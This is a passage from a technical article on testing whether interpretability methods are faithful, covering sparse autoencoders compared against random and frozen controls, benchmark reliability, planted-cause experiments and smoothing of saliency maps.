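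Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions. The average interpretability score did not show this difference. The noise control's latents also had consistently high entropy, but they responded to many unrelated tokens and their descriptions predicted little, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction.

Researchers made a similar point about the study in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They accepted the result but attributed it largely to latents that respond to single tokens, which are the easiest to score. One reply quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the latents in that control also responded to single tokens, and Anthropic could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

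Agreement between SAE training runs separates trained models from random ones more clearly than detection scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply, but descriptions of the latents could still score well on detection.

Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. Chess is a useful test because the board position is known exactly. Trained and random models may be harder to tell apart on language, since individual words are already sparse and meaningful before a model processes them.

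### Recovering known features

A model with random weights shows what can produce a good score, but not how many of a trained model's features an SAE has found. To measure that, Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. The *Matryoshka* design in the table trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

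| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the features were equally frequent, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs must have failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

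With realistic feature frequencies, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered mainly the most common features. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most features. The missing features contribute little to a typical activation, but someone looking for signs of a rare and dangerous behaviour may need them.

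The synthetic features in that test occurred independently, unlike features in language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with correlated and hierarchical features. TopK's average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same dataset with its recommended settings. The SAEs covered five designs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka but not TopK, and their similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The two studies matched latents to features differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, Chanin's results suggest that the failures depend partly on how researchers train the SAEs, not only on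 the designs.

### Partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. They compared an ordinary SAE with three restricted ones. In the *frozen decoder*, each latent's direction is random and never changes. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, a direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

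The restricted SAEs' main scores were close to those of the ordinary SAE, at 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. The probing test used only the best latent for each concept. The editing test copies selected latent values from one input to another. For example, it may replace some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves other facts.

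The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different SAEs. The frozen decoder nearly matched the ordinary SAE on probing but did much worse on editing, scoring 0.55. Even an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts. The soft-frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE on editing but not on probing.

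Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. The remaining comparisons do not show that the SAEs performed equally well, because each SAE had only three runs and a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

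### What the restricted SAEs could still learn

A cosine limit of 0.8 allows a latent's direction to turn by up to 37° from its random starting direction, r. The latent's direction can therefore become 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. If u is a feature of the model, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

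Several latents could also represent a feature together. If ten latents contain the same u but have unrelated random parts, the learned parts add up to a length of 6 and the random parts to about 2.5. The sum then has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the feature, although no single latent exceeds 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues calculated a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent's starting direction is within 0.8 of a given feature. A soft-frozen latent is therefore extremely unlikely to be able to point exactly along a chosen feature, but the partial matches described above remain possible. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. With isotropic random directions that could not move at all, the score fell to 0.56, and the variance explained fell from 69% to 43%, so even the small movement allowed by the 0.95 limit seems to have mattered.

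Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active. Interpretability and probing scores depend on those activations and not directly on the decoder's directions, so a frozen decoder is a weak control for both. A frozen encoder is a better control, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

Even the frozen encoder received activations from a trained language model, which already contain information about topics, languages and sentiment. A random combination of them can pick up some of that information, and the probing test uses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary of this size will contain some useful latents by chance.

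These controls show that a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, though it may still have found some. If a measure gives similar scores to good and poor dictionaries, it can't be used to tell which kind an ordinary SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their results with synthetic data are more direct evidence of SAE failure, because they could compare the latents with the true features.

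### Reliability of the benchmarks

Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. For one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the single-latent probing score varied enough across random seeds that a difference between two SAEs would need to exceed about 0.035 to be reliable. The headline probing gap in the study by Korznikov and colleagues was 0.03. They averaged over several runs, so the threshold does not apply exactly, but the test still provides little evidence about a gap of that size.

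Two of the measures had more serious problems. *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents most important for detecting one concept and checks whether the model's activations still reveal related concepts. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and measures how much removing latents linked to gender reduces this bias. With 500 latents removed, scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained longer. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs at the standard setting. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

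Probing did better on synthetic data, where its scores generally rose with the similarity between latents and true features. But the scores did not reliably distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although the latents' similarity to the true features varied widely. A version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure overall, but it was still poor at separating variants of the same design.

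Chanin could not use synthetic data to validate automated interpretability scores, which require real text, or the editing test, which requires a real language model. Good agreement between repeated runs shows that these tests are consistent but doesn't establish that they measure the right thing.

### Evidence from interventions

A more direct test of whether a model uses a latent is to change the latent and observe the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a direction inside a language model that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing just 16 of the SAE's 16,384 latents changed it on 12.1%, while removing random latents changed it on 0.7%.

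Random latents are a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive latent has no effect. In a stricter comparison, removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the direction changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements. The experimenters chose the more effective set using both alignment and the output's sensitivity to each latent, so its advantage comes partly from that selection. Even so, a very small part of the dictionary accounted for two thirds of the direction's effect.

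Latents for single tokens can also affect a model's output, although random models have them too. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that removing such a latent lowered the model's score for the corresponding token across six language models and three SAE families. But the same token could depend on one latent in one SAE and be represented redundantly in another. The effect of removing a latent therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

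Changing an activation in almost any direction may affect the output, so an effect on the output is not enough to show that a latent is one of the model's own features. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents whose estimated effect on the model exceeded a fixed threshold. An ordinary SAE had 328, one with a random decoder had 225, and one with a random encoder had 3,040. The random encoder activated nearly all its latents at once, so many more of them could affect the output, and this count would rank the worst of the three dictionaries first.

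A more informative test is whether a latent affects what it should and little else. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with 22 features. In an accurate SAE, removing the matching latent typically affected the intended feature about 169 times as much as everything else. In a deliberately poor SAE, the typical ratio was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature appeared alone. Two latents in the accurate SAE had the same problem, which comparing directions would have missed because theirs matched the true features almost perfectly.

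Tests on language models have had mixed results. *ScopeSAE* (2026) strengthened and weakened latents associated with helpful or harmful behaviour and checked whether the responses changed in the expected direction. The SAE it introduced passed all four versions of the test, but each of the other SAEs failed at least one. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines attempts to suppress personal information with SAEs, cites evidence that the effect of steering Llama 3.1 with latents depends heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. An intervention can also fail because of how the latents were chosen. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), an SAE trained from scratch on a model for images and text yielded no effective latents, but all the top candidates were active on every test example, so the ranking could not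 identify any that were specific to the task.

Simple methods may also control a model better than an SAE. Chanin cites AxBench, a study in which prompting and a direction computed from labelled examples both steered models better than SAEs did. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a later paper replies that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Neither result settles whether SAEs find real features, because a latent could accurately describe part of the model's computation and still be an inefficient way to control the model.

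The absorption experiment on the word "short" by Chanin and colleagues is some of the strongest evidence that an SAE can capture something a language model uses. They traced the effect of removing a latent to the "starts with S" direction within it. A high interpretability score or a general change in the output could not have shown this.

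## How to test whether a regularizer made an explanation truer

The experiment on the word "short" was convincing because its result could have refuted a specific claim. Researchers can test a smoothing or sparsity penalty in the same way. Besides comparing a score with and without the penalty, they need to measure how much the penalty raises that score for explanations that contain no information about what the model learned.

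### State the claim and its scale

A testable claim about a map specifies a change to the image, the size of that change and the output it affects. For example, one could claim that the map's total within any 32-by-32 square of a photograph predicts how far the score for "dog" will fall when that square is covered with grey. "This map shows what mattered" is too vague to test. Smoothing may make the claim about squares more accurate while making the same map worse at predicting the effect of single pixels, just as the smoothed slope of the rippled line was better for large steps and worse for small ones.

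When the claim behind an explanation is precise, we can sometimes tell that a correction is right before testing it. Networks that take DNA sequences as input usually receive four numbers for each position, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Suppose the gradients for the four numbers at one position are all 5. A map that shows only the gradient for the letter present would give this position a high score, although the gradients predict that replacing the letter would have no effect. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* removes the part of the gradient that points away from valid sequences by subtracting the average of the four gradients from each one. The score becomes 0, which is correct if the score is meant to show the effect of replacing the letter. The corrected maps also look cleaner, but the reason for the correction is how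 DNA is encoded, not how the maps look.

### Change only the strength

The next step is to run the method at several regularization strengths, including zero, with the same model, inputs and measure. A researcher who wants to report the best strength should choose it on one set of inputs and test it on another.

*NoiseGrad* (2021) reports a sweep of this kind for a method that averages maps over noisy copies of the network's weights. On a variant of the MNIST digits, the maps generally matched the object's known position better as the noise increased, until the noise had reduced the network's accuracy by about 5%. Unlike a single comparison, a sweep can show where an improvement stops. But these scores measured how well the maps located the object, and a network may not use the whole object.

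Sparse dictionaries need a fresh training run at each regularization strength, because earlier settings can affect which features they learn. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on a toy model with an average of 11 active features. An SAE that began with 20 active latents and gradually moved to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that began with 2 and moved to 11 kept many incorrect latents.

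### Use a control that contains nothing learned

The researcher then applies the same regularizer to maps from a network with scrambled weights and tests those maps on the *trained* network. Testing them on the scrambled network would not work as a control, because a map can faithfully explain that network and deserve a high score there.

Random maps and edge detectors can also serve as baselines. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) planted simple shapes in images and found that edge filters, which don't use the network, could outperform explanation methods when the shape's position varied. Without that comparison, the explanation methods' scores might have seemed acceptable.

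An uninformative explanation can also score differently on different tasks. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied maps that should highlight a *motif*, a short DNA pattern that a protein binds. If the motif has L letters and the sequence has N, a random stretch of L letters covers an average fraction L/(N − L + 1) of the motif. In a sequence of 512 letters, this is 0.038 for a motif of 19 letters and 0.020 for one of 10. The same raw score is therefore better evidence that a map is informative when the motif is shorter.

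### Add an equally restrictive but ugly constraint

Smoothing reduces the number of free values in an explanation and also makes it look natural. A second control keeps the number of free values the same but removes the natural look. For example, each of the 784 values in Fong and Vedaldi's mask applies to roughly one block of 64 neighbouring pixels. In the control, each value would apply to 64 pixels scattered at random across the photograph, so the masks would look like static.

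The same idea works for blurring a saliency map. The researcher averages each pixel's score with the scores of eight distant pixels, chosen at random beforehand, instead of those of its eight neighbours. If the errors in the scores are independent, both methods reduce the typical error to a third. How much of the true pattern each method preserves depends on whether the pixels it averages together are similarly important.

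If the smooth and ugly constraints improve the explanation equally, the improvement is not evidence that the network relies on smooth regions. It may come entirely from having fewer explanations to choose from, as in Gupta and colleagues' theorem about shuffled inputs. If only the smooth constraint helps, neighbouring pixels probably have similar effects on the network, provided the test does not favour patches. The comparison should therefore measure how well each map predicts the effects of the same interventions, not the damage caused by removing its top-ranked pixels.

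For MACO, an ugly constraint could give each wave the strength that natural images have at some other frequency, so that the optimizer still controls only the phases. For sparse dictionaries, the frozen random directions of Korznikov and colleagues come close to such a constraint, but they are more restrictive than an ordinary SAE. It is therefore more informative if they perform nearly as well as the SAE than if the SAE performs clearly better. Matching two constraints exactly is difficult because how easily an explanation can be fitted depends on more than its number of free values.

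### Predict the effects of new interventions

Finally, the researcher uses the explanation to predict the effects of changes that weren't used to produce or tune it. If the researcher used grey squares to help choose the width of a blur, the test might instead insert patches from other photographs, recolour an area or move an object. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the outcome of a removal test can depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which class's score is measured, so it makes sense to vary all three. The researcher should write down the predictions before running the model.

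It also helps to check that the intervention removes evidence. One of the networks that Han and Kim trained gave a completely masked DNA sequence a score of 0.596 for containing a binding site, which was above the threshold for "yes". As they masked more of each sequence in the order given by the saliency map, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555, then rose to 0.767 with a quarter of the letters masked, and ended at 0.596. The masking was evidently adding a signal. Running the network once on a fully masked input would have revealed the problem.

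### An invented example

Suppose a researcher smooths maps from a trained network and from a scrambled one, then tests both sets on the trained network. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Trained network's maps | Scrambled network's maps | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| With smoothing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Smoothing raised the trained network's score by 0.15 and the scrambled network's by 0.20, so an increase of this size does not require any information about what the trained network learned. The smoothed maps from the scrambled network even scored higher than the unsmoothed maps from the trained one. Readers of a paper that reported only the trained network's maps would see only the improvement of 0.15.

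This doesn't show that smoothing made the explanation less faithful. The margin may have shrunk because scores are harder to raise near the top of the scale. Han and Kim correct a score *s* for the score π that an uninformative explanation would get:

corrected score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

If π is the scrambled network's score, the corrected score is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 without smoothing and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 with it, so smoothing made no difference by this measure. The four numbers don't determine whether the margin or the corrected score is the better measure, so the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

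The change in the margin could also be due to chance. If each score were the share of correct predictions on a separate set of images, each set would need about 1,500 images for a fall of 0.05 to exceed two standard errors. Testing all four kinds of map on the same images would usually require fewer.

Even a precise result would not explain why both scores rose. Smoothing might have removed errors from the trained network's maps while helping the scrambled network's maps cover the object in the middle of each photograph. Using the ugly constraint or repeating the test with objects away from the centre would help separate these effects.

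### Planting a known cause

The true reason for a network's answer is normally unknown, so some researchers build a task in which they know it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random. They altered the photographs that had one of the labels, for instance by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of an area. Only the alteration could reveal the label, so any network with high accuracy must have used the alteration.

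Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70% of which were more than 95% accurate. A correct map for a network this accurate should put nearly all of its score in the area that the alteration could affect. None of the five methods they tested, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, did so consistently. When the area covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its score there, compared with 40% for a uniform map. They recommend a "dry run" of this kind before using a method on a network whose basis for its predictions is unknown.

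*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) compared explanation maps from two networks shown medical images with an added tag. One network had learned to rely on the tag, and the other was a normal network that served as a control. If both networks' maps highlight the tag, the highlight is not evidence that a network uses it.

Other experiments vary how much the network relies on the planted cause. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to some of the training images, using a different colour for each class. It trains 11 separate classifiers, with the share of images containing the block ranging from 0% to 100%. The more a classifier depends on the block, the less weight a good explanation should give to the real contents of the image.

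*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ran a similar test using a watermark on photographs of zebras. When 25% of the zebra photographs had the watermark, its average rank in the maps was already about 2.3, although it changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6%. As more of the photographs were watermarked, the effect on accuracy grew to 50%, but the rank improved only to 1.5. The maps revealed the shortcut even when it had little effect on accuracy, but they poorly reflected how much the network depended on it.

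### Planted causes with different amounts of smoothing

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) published the most informative study of blurring, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They combined four photographs into a two-by-two grid, computed a map for one photograph's class, and measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell in that photograph's quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. They then blurred the maps with filters up to 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide.

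With VGG11, blurring with wider filters gave better results for both integrated gradients and gradient × input. At the greatest width, integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM. With ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which ResNet18 uses and their VGG11 did not. When they added it to VGG11, blurring no longer helped gradient × input.

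The blur and the square target were the same in each case, so the fit between them alone can't have produced the improvement. The map also had to contain a regional pattern that averaging could bring out. For example, suppose the correct quarter contains the scores 3 and −1, and another quarter contains 2 and −2. The correct quarter has 3 of the total positive score of 5, or 60%. Averaging within each quarter changes the scores to 1 and 1 in the correct quarter and 0 and 0 in the other, so the correct quarter now has 100%.

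For piecewise linear networks, gradient × input scores add up to the output, apart from a constant. A region's total can therefore be accurate even when its individual pixel scores look erratic. In that case, blurring changes what the scores measure from each pixel's contribution to each region's.

In the ordinary grid, however, a photograph of one dog can affect the score for another dog, so a highlight in the "wrong" quarter may be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version of the network in which only one quarter could influence each class score. The unblurred gradient-based maps were almost perfect on this test, because pixels that can't affect the output have a gradient of zero. Blurring, which had improved localization on the ordinary grid, made it slightly worse here by spreading scores into quarters known to be irrelevant.

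SmoothGrad did better in a test with planted genetic variants. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants, using data from about 300,000 people. They added 400 artificial variants related to height in four ways, and measured what share of them appeared among the 1% of variants with the highest scores. SmoothGrad increased this share by about 0.16 on average across four attribution methods and the types of effect. In a separate test with as many decoy variants as real ones, it raised the share of real variants at the top by about 0.06.

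This is good evidence that averaging removed some errors. The comparison used the same trained network with and without SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad doesn't mix the scores of neighbouring variants, so the positions of the planted variants gave it no advantage. But Reynolds and Pan averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 people before ranking the variants. The gain is therefore for a summary of the whole network and may not apply to an explanation of one person's predicted height.

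### Planted features with different amounts of sparsity

For sparse dictionaries, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced the synthetic dataset that Korznikov and colleagues also used. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on it with 15 to 45 active latents, using five random seeds at each sparsity level.

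With more active latents, the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of the features but produced more false positives. The F1 score combines these two errors and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully extract it at any sparsity level.

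Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of any SAE type but were poor at finding the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction improved while the latents got worse. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to reproduce the activations more accurately.

### When the planted cause suits the regularizer

A watermark is a compact patch, so finding it is an easy test for a method that prefers compact patches. In one text experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted the label in the words "a" and "the", which were scattered through beer reviews. The models they tested normally include a penalty for selecting words that are not next to each other. They removed this penalty because the planted words were not adjacent, and nearly all the models then selected the right words almost as well as possible. The change was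 reasonable, but if the cue had been a single phrase, the penalty might have looked like an improvement.

One defence of synthetic tests is that failure on a favourable test is still informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs fail when every feature is a direction by design, they are unlikely to work on real language models. This is persuasive as long as the synthetic data are not harder in some other way, such as having more overlap between features. Success would be much weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, real models may contain phenomena nobody has thought to simulate.

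A better test of a smoothing penalty would plant causes of the network's output in different shapes, such as a solid patch, the same number of scattered pixels, and alternating stripes. If smoothing makes the explanation more accurate only for the patch, the gain depends on an assumption built into the penalty, that the important pixels form a solid region. The test would still leave open which of these shapes most resembles what an ordinary network uses.

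A network may also have good reason to use pixels outside the planted cause. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses images in which a shape appears against smoothed noise, so nearby pixels have similar noise. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus some noise, and its neighbour contains only the same noise. A network can recover the signal by subtracting the second pixel from the first. It then depends on the second pixel, even though that pixel contains no information about the label by itself. A benchmark that counts a highlight on the second pixel as a mistake is testing whether the explanation finds pixels that are informative in the data, rather than whether it finds the pixels the network uses.

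A network may also ignore a cause that researchers expect it to use. For two of the five proteins that Han and Kim examined, maps almost never found the known motif. The networks gave random DNA sequences higher scores than real binding sites (0.983 against 0.745 for one protein and 0.946 against 0.917 for the other). They probably did not need the motif, so the maps that left it out may have been accurate.

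### Asking people to predict the output

An explanation that describes a model well should help someone predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see the original input, output and explanation, and predict what will happen when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is closer to testing an explanation on new interventions.

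In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps helped people predict a network's output on new images, but people who saw the maps were still right only 60.7% of the time. On images that the network had misclassified, they were right 43.8% or 49.2% of the time, depending on the type of error. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that maps made people better at predicting a model's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. The maps seem to have made people more willing to expect a mistake, whether or not the model made one. Such maps would therefore look more helpful in a study that included more of the model's errors.

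In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict an AI's output. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a wavy line. The class depended on whether one section contained an added peak or valley, which was hard to spot among the line's random fluctuations. A heat map highlighted that section, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight to cover only part of it. Each participant had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, and guessing would be right half the time.

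| Overlap with the correct section | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. Even with a perfect heat map, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and 11 of those 23 could not describe the rule.

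Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how well they did. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% overlap. Ratings were consistently related to accuracy only in the group with fully correct heat maps.

For real saliency methods, there is weaker evidence that people perform better with explanations that score higher on faithfulness. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier comparisons on images. One found no relationship between automatic scores and how well people performed with the AI. Another found no clear link between automatic scores and people's predictions, and a negative link on some datasets. In the third, the best method depended on whether methods were judged by automatic scores, people's ratings or people's performance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* also reports that automatic measures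 typically diverge from user study results.

Faithfulness may still be useful to people despite these findings. The methods in the earlier comparisons differed in appearance as well as accuracy, and people can often recognize an image without the map. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) adds that simple multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses and may not be sensitive enough to detect real differences.

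All the heat maps in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had the same amount of smoothing, so the experiment isolates the effect of correctness but can't show whether smoothing helps. The same task could be used to vary both smoothing and correctness. If smoothing improved people's predictions when the highlight was in the right place, it would have made accurate information easier to use. If it also made people more confident when the highlight was in the wrong place, they would need some other way to tell correct maps from incorrect ones.

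### Reading the results

The readings in the table assume that the differences are larger than chance would explain.

| Pattern of results | Reading |
|---|---|
| The regularizer improves predictions of new interventions at the stated scale, the scrambled control improves less, and unregularized explanations approach the same result with more samples | Noise removed |
| Predictions improve for large changes, such as covering a region, but get worse for small ones | Question changed |
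| The same details appear for the trained and scrambled models, and altering those details has no effect on the trained model's output | Content supplied by the prior |
| The smooth and ugly constraints improve predictions equally | Undecided, because the gain may come from restricting the choice of explanations |
| The headline score rises, but the margin over the control shrinks or depends on the scale | Undecided until predictions of new interventions are available |
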